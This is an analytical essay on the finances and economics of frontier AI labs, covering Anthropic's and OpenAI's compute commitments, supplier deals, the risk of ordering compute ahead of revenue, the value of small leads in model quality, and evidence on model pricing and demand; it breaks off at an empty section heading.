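OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Its commitments are more than 14 times its run rate, compared with 11 times for Anthropic. Part of this difference arises because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, books some partner sales at full price. Anthropic's fees to partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, about a sixth of its revenue. If Anthropic subtracted these fees from its revenue, its run rate would be about $68 billion and its commitments 13 times that.

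The losses differ far more than the ratios do. In the third quarter, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It spent over two dollars for each dollar of revenue, and investors have to cover the difference. Its Oracle contract starts in 2027 and averages about $60 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue run rate.

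### Suppliers that invest, resell and compete

Anthropic and OpenAI have both persuaded the companies that sell them compute to help pay for it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add $15 billion, and Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI this year and Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

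Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on that company's chips. If the compute costs $6 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion, and it can report $10 billion of sales. The lab gets compute it couldn't otherwise have afforded. Critics call these deals circular because they make demand for compute look higher than the demand the lab's customers are paying for.

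Suppliers' investments cover only part of the bill, however. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, including the conditional part, is about 30% of what Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon. The figure is about 35% for Google and Anthropic, and about 36% for Amazon and OpenAI. Customers and other investors must provide the rest. Suppliers can also end up investing less than they planned. Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI became a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

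Suppliers can also use their stronger credit ratings to help a lab finance chips. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, which makes borrowing expensive. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion. Anthropic can also draw up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google by issuing them notes that convert into shares.

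This help makes Anthropic dependent on companies whose interests differ from its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell competing models, and their cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. They can see its prices and could steer customers towards their own products. Their influence comes from these contracts, and they have little formal power over the company because business partners mostly hold shares without ordinary voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

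Anthropic's most vulnerable compute deal is with SpaceXAI, a direct rival. The deal began in May at $1.25 billion a month, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and will reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. That is $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was paying for all its compute in the third quarter. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can drop the capacity if demand is lower than expected, but SpaceXAI can also take it back if it needs the chips for Grok or finds a bigger customer, and few labs could replace that much compute in three months.

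Compute suppliers can also depend on the labs they serve. OpenAI may account for around 45% of Oracle's order backlog, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. A supplier in that position would probably rather renegotiate than push its main customer into bankruptcy.

### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

In the February interview, Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute, given that Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within perhaps one to three years. Such AI could do the work of Nobel Prize winners and would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so buying compute cautiously seemed to make sense only for someone who thought it was further off.

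Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Businesses need time to adopt a new tool, and a drug invented by AI would still have to go through trials and manufacture. The delay might be one or two years, or conceivably five. But data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a lab has to order them before it knows when the revenue will arrive.

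His example starts from Anthropic's revenue run rate of about $10 billion at the beginning of 2026, after three years of roughly tenfold growth. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He said nothing could save the company if he ordered $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis and revenue came to $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion.

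That is the harshest version, because it assumes that a lab spends every dollar it expects to earn on compute. Later in the interview, Amodei gave a rule of thumb in which half of a lab's compute serves customers and each dollar of that half supports three dollars of revenue. A lab would then earn $1.50 per dollar of compute, close to Anthropic's figure for the third quarter. The table applies the rule to a lab that starts with $10 billion and grows fivefold a year, regardless of the growth it expected. It leaves out all costs except compute.

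| Yearly growth expected | Time between order and use | Revenue expected | Compute ordered | Revenue earned | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1 year | $100bn | $67bn | $50bn | −$17bn |
| Tenfold | 2 years | $1,000bn | $667bn | $250bn | −$417bn |
| Sevenfold | 2 years | $490bn | $327bn | $250bn | −$77bn |
| Fivefold | 2 years | $250bn | $167bn | $250bn | +$83bn |

Most of the damage comes from the delay. A lab that overestimates its annual growth by a factor of two ends up with half the expected revenue after one year and a quarter after two. Anthropic could have paid for the mistake out of its cash if the delay were one year, but a two-year delay would have bankrupted it even with the proceeds of the November share sale.

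Ordering too little compute also hurts a lab, but the lab can usually survive it. For example, a lab with $100 billion of compute might expect $150 billion of revenue and get demand for $240 billion. Serving all of that demand would take $80 billion of the compute, leaving $20 billion for research instead of $50 billion. The lab would make a huge profit but risk having a worse model next year. Amodei concluded that profits in this industry mostly show that a lab underestimated demand, and losses that it overestimated demand.

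Patel replied that if businesses were slow to hire the geniuses, a lab could put them to work itself by starting companies or doing AI research. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year was so much better than $300 billion, Patel said it was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but he thought the returns diminished and the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also pointed out that nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. He expected industry spending to reach several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, roughly what Patel thought the forecasts implied.

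On financial grounds alone, Amodei has the stronger argument. Under his rule of thumb, a lab that ordered for tenfold growth over two years would make $333 billion if that growth came and lose $417 billion if growth was fivefold. Ordering for fivefold growth would make $83 billion in either case. The bigger order has the higher average return only if the chance of tenfold growth is above two thirds, and that ignores the risk of bankruptcy. Amodei gave odds of about 50/50 to his own hunch that such AI was one to two years away, or maybe three.

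But Patel's point about competitors is also about how far behind a lab falls if it spends less. If a lab buys $300 billion of compute a year and a rival buys $1 trillion, the rival is buying 3.3 times as much. That puts the lab a little under four months behind if effective compute grows 50-fold a year. Placing the bigger order to gain those four months is reckless if they matter little, but the lead might be worth more than any revenue forecast can show if AI is about to take over AI research.

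Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough compute for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for another full year of tenfold growth. Its run rate then grew about eightfold in ten months, and it had to buy expensive short-term compute and put up with outages. Anthropic has since ordered much more compute. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Growth has slowed, with revenue up 47% in the third quarter and the run rate up 14% in October. At either pace, Anthropic would grow a little under fivefold in a year. That is the growth rate in Amodei's bankruptcy scenario, but Anthropic can meet its fixed commitments if revenue only doubles, so it has a wide margin for error.

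### What a parent company changes

A division of a large company can survive the same bad forecast. A loss of $77 billion, as in the sevenfold case above, would have used up more than half of the cash Anthropic had before the share sale, and compute contracts last for several years. Google could cover that loss with profits from its other businesses and move the spare chips to search, advertising or cloud customers. So Google can sensibly order closer to the amount that is best on average, while a separate lab must also make sure that it survives the worst case.

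xAI shows another way out, since its parent turned compute that Grok apparently didn't need into rent from Anthropic. A separate lab with spare chips could try to do the same. But this works only while other labs are short of compute. If demand for AI fell everywhere at once, all of them would have spare chips and none would want to rent any.

A lab's parent company also takes on risk when it leases data centers. Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had signed about $1.09 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*. Meta accounted for $279 billion of that and signed another $68 billion in July. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, accounted for $85 billion, so it is less exposed to these leases than Meta.

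### If investors lose their appetite

The autumn of 2026 was a mild test of whether AI labs could raise money in a falling market. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4–1.5 trillion later that month, and $1.2–1.3 trillion after the market fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic still went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its shares rose 17% on the first day. OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion.

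A deeper fall would hurt OpenAI first. It is losing money at a rate of over $40 billion a year, excluding share-based pay. Under the July plan that Stan describes, it would burn $278 billion of cash, about twice what it raised in 2026. Without new investors, it would have to renegotiate its contracts, cut research or quickly find much more revenue.

Anthropic could hold out much longer. If it raised nothing more and its revenue stayed flat at October's rate, its cash would cover its fixed commitments and other costs through 2030. With the additional $150–175 billion of payments, the money would run out around the beginning of 2030. But revenue would probably fall if Anthropic saved money by training weaker models. Some of its suppliers could also fail before it did, because they rely on borrowed money to buy chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that without such financing "contracted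 capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

On 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled, Oracle's shares fell by 9.4%, CoreWeave's by 12.2% and chip company Cerebras's by 17.7%. Microsoft's fell by 3.7% and Meta's barely moved, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*. In a long slump, investors might press Meta or Google to spend less on AI, but neither needs a funding round to train its next model. Google might even gain ground by continuing to build while its rivals cut back. SpaceXAI would be worse placed than either, because its parent relies on Anthropic for $37 billion a year in rent, which could stop with three months' notice.

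Small labs would have the least time. They have neither a parent company nor $250 billion in the bank, and most still depend on investors about as much as Anthropic did in 2024, when customers paid for about 15% of its compute and investors paid for the rest.

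## Why might a small lead in model quality be worth a great deal?

Model quality improves slowly as compute grows, yet labs keep multiplying what they spend. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was clearly better than the last, but in most fields, needing 70 times the resources for a noticeable improvement would count as a failure.

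Ord suggests that revenue may rise much faster than technical quality. If revenue grows more than proportionally to compute, each additional dollar spent earns more than the last, and we should expect a few labs that each invest as much as they can. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company depends on investors who agree with him, goes further. He believes that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it, as eWeek reported, and that the value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential" (*Three Observations*, February 2025).

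### From compute to money

Suppose that quality q rises with the logarithm of compute C, and that each extra unit of quality multiplies a model's value V by the same factor:

q = ln C

V = e^(kq) = C^k

If quality rises with the logarithm of compute and value rises exponentially with quality, then value is proportional to compute raised to the power k. If k is 1, the case that the blog *just a tourist* describes, value is proportional to compute. Ten times the compute brings 3.2 times the value if k is 0.5, and 32 times if k is 1.5. So returns to compute increase only if k is above 1. Altman's "super-exponential" would mean that k rises as models improve, so returns would eventually start to increase whatever k was at first.

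Growing budgets don't prove that k is above 1. If a lab earns vC^k dollars from C dollars of compute and k is below 1, its profit is highest at C = (kv)^(1/(1−k)), where the last dollar of compute earns exactly one dollar. At k = 0.5, this budget quadruples whenever v doubles, for instance because more businesses have learned to use AI. Spending could therefore grow rapidly for years with diminishing returns throughout. If k is above 1, profit has no such peak, and a lab should spend everything it can raise.

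The size of k depends on how much compute improves a model and how much more buyers will pay for the improvement. It will be large if better models can do much more valuable work, and small if existing models already do most of what buyers want. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each further gain in quality adds less to what buyers will pay, as with an ordinary technology, but notes that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative could assume the opposite. It also assumes that the lab has a monopoly. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and energy investment, competition between developers can make revenue respond less to capability, so k may be lower for an individual lab than for AI as a whole.

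### Long tasks

A small difference in error rates matters much more when a job has many steps. The table shows an AI agent's chance of finishing a job if every step has the same, independent chance of going wrong and the agent never fixes a mistake.

| Steps in the task | Success with 1% errors per step | Success with 0.5% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% |

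On short tasks, the two agents succeed almost equally often. The difference is largest at about 140 steps, where the better agent succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. On much longer tasks, both rarely succeed, so the lead is again worth little.

A lead of only a few months may be enough for a model to have half its rival's error rate. Halving the error rate corresponds to doubling the length of task a model can complete, which has recently taken 131 days on METR's measure.

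If customers pay in proportion to task length, as employers pay people for their time, these figures also give an estimate of k. If error rates fall in line with the Chinchilla scaling law, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, k is only 0.155. At the faster pace METR has measured, and with effective compute growing 50-fold a year, k is about 0.5. Even then, k would exceed 1 only if an agent that handles tasks twice as long were worth more than four times as much. That might happen if the longer task lets a customer do without a supervisor as well as a worker, but this is a strong assumption.

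*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested long tasks directly. Models were given a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words, and had to keep a running total as words arrived. This requires accuracy but no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the small open models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and larger models stayed accurate for longer than smaller ones. Another version measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with 80% reliability. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Grok 4 managed 384, although GPT-5 was less than three points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These results may not carry over to real jobs, and a model could in principle split this task into parts.

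The experiments also showed that earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Models that answered without reasoning first made more mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained mistakes, and making the models larger didn't fix this. When errors build up this way, a small lead in accuracy is worth more than the table suggests, because an agent that avoids early mistakes also avoids the later ones they would have caused. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested did not have this problem.

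Self-correction makes a lead worth less on a task of any given length. If an agent corrects 90% of its mistakes, a 1% error rate becomes an effective 0.1%, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that starts with a 0.5% error rate and corrects the same share succeeds 95% of the time. The gap between them becomes large again at 1,000 steps. Agents also differ in how well they correct themselves, and one that corrects 95% of its mistakes leaves half as many uncorrected as one that corrects 90%.

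It is still unsettled whether real agents' risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents run a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. An agent would then have 80% reliability on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the tasks done with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve of success rate against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests that, if anything, the risk rose during tasks for five models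 in METR's older data. The result for newer data depends on how METR obtained its figures for how long the tasks take people.

Whatever the cause, METR's flatter curve makes a lead less valuable on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task 37% of the time, doubling the length of task it can handle raises its success rate to between 50% and 54%, rather than the 61% implied by the steeper curve. High reliability also takes longer to reach. At the recent pace of progress, going from 50% to 80% on the same task takes nine to eleven months, so a customer who needs 80% may see no benefit from a model only four months ahead.

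### Weak links

Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) applies the same arithmetic to whole firms. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, each worker's quality is the share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task, and output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together. A firm in this model can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. If a process has ten tasks, raising every worker's quality from 0.95 to 0.99 increases output by 51%.

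So better work on one task is worth more when the other tasks are done well. Suppose AI does one of the ten tasks and its quality improves from 0.95 to 0.99. The improvement adds more than twice as much output if the other nine tasks are at 0.99 than if they are at 0.90. Kremer concluded that the firms with the best workers bid the most for further good workers. By the same reasoning, firms that already do everything else well should bid the most for a slightly better model. But poor work on another task limits what AI can add. Once the model's own task is at 0.99, doing it perfectly raises output by only 1%, even if a careless approval process ruins a fifth of the product.

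The gains from a better model can also come in jumps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that can hand AI several consecutive steps and check only the final output. Suppose three steps take a person an hour each, and checking the result takes an hour however many of the steps AI did. If AI gets each step right 60% of the time, the firm needs on average more than four and a half hours of checking to get a good result, so it does the work by hand. At 70%, AI becomes slightly quicker than the person, and at 90% it needs less than an hour and a half. A lab that improves its model from 60% to 69% therefore gains nothing from this customer, but another 20 points would save the customer more than half its time.

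Demirer and colleagues found that AI tends to take over adjacent steps in real workflows, which fits their model but doesn't show how large the jumps are. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the remaining tasks well, which changes the return to automating them. A firm may therefore have to automate several tasks together or none.

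### The best seller can serve everyone

Kremer built partly on the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars, which explains why a slightly better performer can earn far more than the next best. Listeners don't accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one, and a recording lets one singer reach all of them at hardly any extra cost. If everyone agrees who is best and prices are similar, the best singer can take most of the market even if listeners barely notice the difference.

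*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines the two theories in one model of an economy. Inputs to production depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the rest, while consumers switch easily between final products, so the most productive suppliers matter disproportionately. An AI model can be in both positions, because it is one input among many in a customer's work and one of several models the customer could easily choose.

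But AI fits Rosen's theory imperfectly. Where answers are easy to check, a buyer can make up for lower quality by running a weaker model several times on the same problem. If a model solves a coding problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct solution, which automatic tests can identify. This doesn't work for legal advice, because finding the one good answer among ten may take as much expertise as writing it. Serving more customers also takes more chips. Anthropic couldn't meet all its demand in 2026, and customers who can't get the best model may well buy the second best.

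### Train once, run many copies

The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. Suppose an improvement costs $1 billion and is worth $20 to each customer. A lab with 100 million customers could earn up to $2 billion from it, while a lab with 10 million could earn at most $200 million and would lose money. The bigger lab can therefore justify paying for a lead that the smaller one can't, even if both have the cash.

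Epoch AI argues that this property gives AI increasing returns to compute. Let T be the compute that trains a model and I the compute that runs it. Running twice as many copies does twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. Better training also reduces the compute needed to do a given job. If x times as much training compute reduces the inference compute needed by a factor of x^c, then

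output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output, because the lab has twice as much compute to run a model that produces twice as much with each unit. With c at 0.5, output would still rise 2.8-fold. So total output can grow faster than total compute even if k, which covers only the improvement in the model, is well below 1. A poorer lab with a tenth of a rival's compute for both training and inference would produce a hundredth of the rival's output if c is 1.

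Epoch AI says this trade between training and inference usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. The argument also assumes stable prices. If doubling the compute quadruples output but halves its price, revenue only doubles, and the increasing returns disappear. Whether revenue grows faster than compute therefore depends on how much more AI work customers would buy at lower prices.

### Being good and being best

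A model that can finish a week-long project is useful however good its rivals are, and this usefulness is the value of absolute quality. The premium for rank is the extra revenue a lab earns because its model is better than the others. A lab can have a very useful model and earn no premium for rank.

A small lead in model quality could be worth a great deal if value rises exponentially with quality. Suppose a customer values the best model at $100 a month and the second best at $90, and each costs $20 to run. If the weaker lab cuts its price to $20, the leader can charge at most $30, for a margin of $10. If both models become $50 more valuable, the leader still earns $10 and the customer keeps the rest. But if both become ten times as valuable, the difference between them grows to $100 a month, and so does the leader's margin. The leader could therefore stay the same number of months ahead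 and earn more from that lead every year.

A leading lab can also lose the premium it earns from its rank even if its own model doesn't change. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes that demand for a model depends on how it compares with its rivals, so each lab's investment lowers the value of its rivals' existing models. Even a leader loses value rapidly if it stops investing for a while, and a small early advantage can grow until one lab takes the whole market. These results are theoretical and depend on the assumption that customers care a great deal about relative capability.

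The assumption that a small lead is worth a great deal is most plausible in contests. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading, where a marginally faster system can take the profit from a tiny mispricing, and of lawyers trying to defeat each other's arguments. Security is similar, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If two trading firms buy the same model, neither gains an advantage over the other, but either would fall behind if it gave the model up. The lab can therefore charge both a high price, even though the model leaves them jointly no better off.

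A small lead wins nearly everything only when luck plays little part. Under a standard formula for games, which Fogelson and colleagues compare to a lottery, each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, so a player twice as strong as its opponent wins 67% of the time. If strength were proportional to compute, OpenAI, with its 1.5-fold lead over Anthropic in chips at the end of 2025, would have won 60% of contests between the two.

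There may also be more than one ranking. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models labs that compete on several abilities, such as mathematics, coding and science. Diminishing returns can bring the labs' overall performance close together at the frontier, while each lab keeps its relative strengths. A lab that is third overall but is best at coding could then still earn a premium from programmers.

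### When a better model adds nothing

On many tasks, improving a model eventually adds little value. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues add that the way a model is used can also limit the value of improving it. If an app responds only to a fixed list of voice commands, a model that understands rarer words doesn't improve it.

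Tasks often also have a floor, a level of quality below which a model has no value. A self-driving system that is almost safe is a liability, as just a tourist puts it, and a trading model slightly below break-even loses money. As models improve, their value on a single task therefore tends to start at nothing, rise steeply and then level off. A lead is worth the most while the leader is above the floor and its rivals are still below it. A lab that is seven months ahead could have each newly possible task to itself for about seven months.

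The overall value of better models then depends on how much work models can't quite do yet. If every further step in quality opened up the same amount of new work, value would rise only with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add the same amount. For k to be 1, each tenfold increase must add nine times as much value as all the earlier ones together. Neither that pace nor increasing returns, if they exist, could last long, because OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined run rate of about $130 billion, and multiplying it by ten three times would exceed the output of the world economy.

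The phase could also end early, or never start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many businesses still struggle to adopt AI, and that labs may cut back sharply on scaling if revenue disappoints. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a lab with less capital could eventually catch up on tasks that have a ceiling. But it would earn little from doing so, because its rivals would be selling something just as good.

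## Do customers pay more for the best model?

Customers spend most of their money on expensive models, although cheaper ones process almost half of the tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach over four hundred models through one connection. The records cover 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026 and include what each anonymous user paid. In the final week, closed models processed 52% of the tokens and received 85% of the spending, so a token from a closed model cost, on average, about five times as much as one from an open-weight model.

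Spending also became much more concentrated among a few labs over those two years, even though token use became less concentrated. By April, spending was about as concentrated as in a market with three equal sellers.

Most economic studies of demand for AI models rely on data from OpenRouter, because it is one of the few places where many labs' models compete side by side. But OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Its customers are mostly developers and start-ups, and it has no data on people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps.

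### The price ladder

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the prices of six strong models in July 2026. Some models use far more tokens than others to do the same job, so the table gives both the price per token and the cost of running each model through every test in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of running the whole index | Speed (tokens per second) |
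|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, open-weight) | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |

Fable 5 cost about eight times as much to run as GLM-5.2, which was only about five points behind the best closed model on the index. Anthropic also charged twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for its own Opus 4.8. The brand is the same in that comparison, but there are no figures for how many customers chose Fable 5 over Opus 4.8.

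*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how price relates to quality across 152 models. Each additional point on the quality index went with a price about 4% higher, which compounds to almost 50% over ten points. Among models of similar age from the same developer, ten points went with a price nearly 70% higher. This is the exponential relation between quality and value that increasing returns would require. But the index alone explains only a tenth of the variation in prices, and a point near the top of the scale may be worth more or less than one near the bottom.

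Whether a model was open or closed affected its price much more. At the same index score, an open-weight model cost 87% less than a closed one. On those 2025 figures, a five-point lead would account for a price 20–30% higher, and most of an eightfold price difference would come from one model being closed and the other open. The pattern was less consistent by July 2026. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest of the six to run, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cost over three times as much as GLM-5.2.

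An earlier study by Nagle and Yue, which Taboga cites, put the average price per million tokens at $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, but the closed models still handled around 80% of the tokens in mid-2025. The study estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by moving work to open models where they were good enough. Those customers were either wasting a lot of money or paying for something that benchmarks don't measure.

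### How buyers react to prices and new releases

If customers care a lot about having the best model, the lab that sells it should be able to raise its price without losing many of them. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price.

Customers' sensitivity to price is hard to estimate for AI models because better models usually cost more. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The cheaper models were mostly weaker too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of price from the effect of quality or show that customers are nearly indifferent to price.

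Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by using open-weight models, which any company with enough chips can host. Different hosts sell the same model at different prices on the same day, so its quality is held constant. A 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more use. Borri and colleagues ran a similar test on more detailed data and found no significant effect. Both tests measure how users choose between hosts of one model, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those choices for them. Neither test measures how many customers Anthropic would lose if it charged more for Claude.

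Labs rarely change prices in ways that could show whether customers pay more for the best model. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices. Closed labs mostly offer a better model at the same price, so any extra value customers place on quality shows up in which models they choose and how much they use them.

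Consumers say they are sensitive to price. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if it cost 25% more. Some 44% would keep their plan, 22% would take a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. If they all did as they said, OpenAI would lose at least a quarter of its revenue from them. The sample is small, and people in surveys like this tend to overstate how they would react, but the answers give little support to the idea that subscribers would pay almost anything for a favourite model.

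New releases show competition on quality more clearly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), a preliminary version of the OpenRouter work, found that demand for a better model jumps at once and levels off within a few weeks. But the new users often come from the same lab's older models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, had taken few users from other models when it was released and seems to have brought in new demand.

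Customers also stayed with Claude when a rival model cost less and scored higher on a coding benchmark. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on the benchmark without extended reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. Developers took up the Google model quickly but still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark did not measure, or that coding tools may have been built around it.

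Firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which has more established companies among its customers, show a similar attachment. By mid-2025 about half of them used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. But most of those using several models still sent over 90% of their work to a single one, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mainly experimenting with the others.

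Labs hold their rank on OpenRouter longer than individual models do, according to Borri and colleagues. In early 2026, only 35% of the ten models that earned the most were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten labs. But individual users show little loyalty to a lab, at least at first. Only 13% of new Anthropic accounts were still active in their twelfth week, the highest share among the five large developers compared.

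### How long a model can earn a premium

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a model's commercial life is short. Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives. This means that Anthropic has no large group of customers who are content with last year's model. A lab that stopped releasing models would not necessarily lose that 80% within six months, though, since many customers upgrade because a better Claude is available at a similar price.

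Research is therefore closer to a running cost than to a long-term investment. When the newsletter OnlyCFO counted half of Anthropic's research spending as a cost of sales, the company's gross margin for the first half of 2026 fell from around 85% to about 55%. OnlyCFO admits that the choice of half is arbitrary, but the margin is respectable even on this basis.

Undercutting by competitors looks much faster if one tracks the price of a given level of capability rather than the prices of models already on sale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses an index built from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks. Models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper each year, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, though the margin of error runs from 10% to 59%. The whole difference came from new models that offered more capability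 for similar prices.

Other studies track the price of the cheapest model that can do a given job, which falls much faster. Zhu reports that Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI put the drop at about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model with GPT-4's abilities fell by a factor of a thousand in two years.

| Price followed | Fall per year | Time to halve | Source |
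|---|---|---|---|
| A model already on sale | 7% | About 10 years | Zhu |
| A given capability, across the whole market | 40% | 16 months | Zhu |
| The cheapest way to complete a given task | 13-fold | 3.2 months | Epoch AI |
| The cheapest model at GPT-4's level | About 32-fold | 2.4 months | Demirer and colleagues |

These figures are consistent because they apply to different customers. A customer who tests every new model and always moves to the cheapest adequate one gets the thirteenfold decline, while one who stays with a familiar lab gets something closer to the slower declines. A lab's premium therefore lasts longest with customers who don't shop around. At the thirteenfold rate, the cost of work that needed Fable 5 in July 2026 would fall to that of GLM-5.2's work in about ten months. At Zhu's rate, it would take four years.

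The decline may also have slowed. Zhu finds no fall in the first seven months of 2026, and half of the total decline since January 2025 came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini arrived. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. However, that test applies token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month and covers only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so it is weak evidence about whether the estimate is right.

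Competition at each price is getting tougher. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so a new model probably has between a few months and half a year before someone sells something similar for much less. Anthropic's revenue by age of model fits that estimate well.

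### Anthropic's slow quarter

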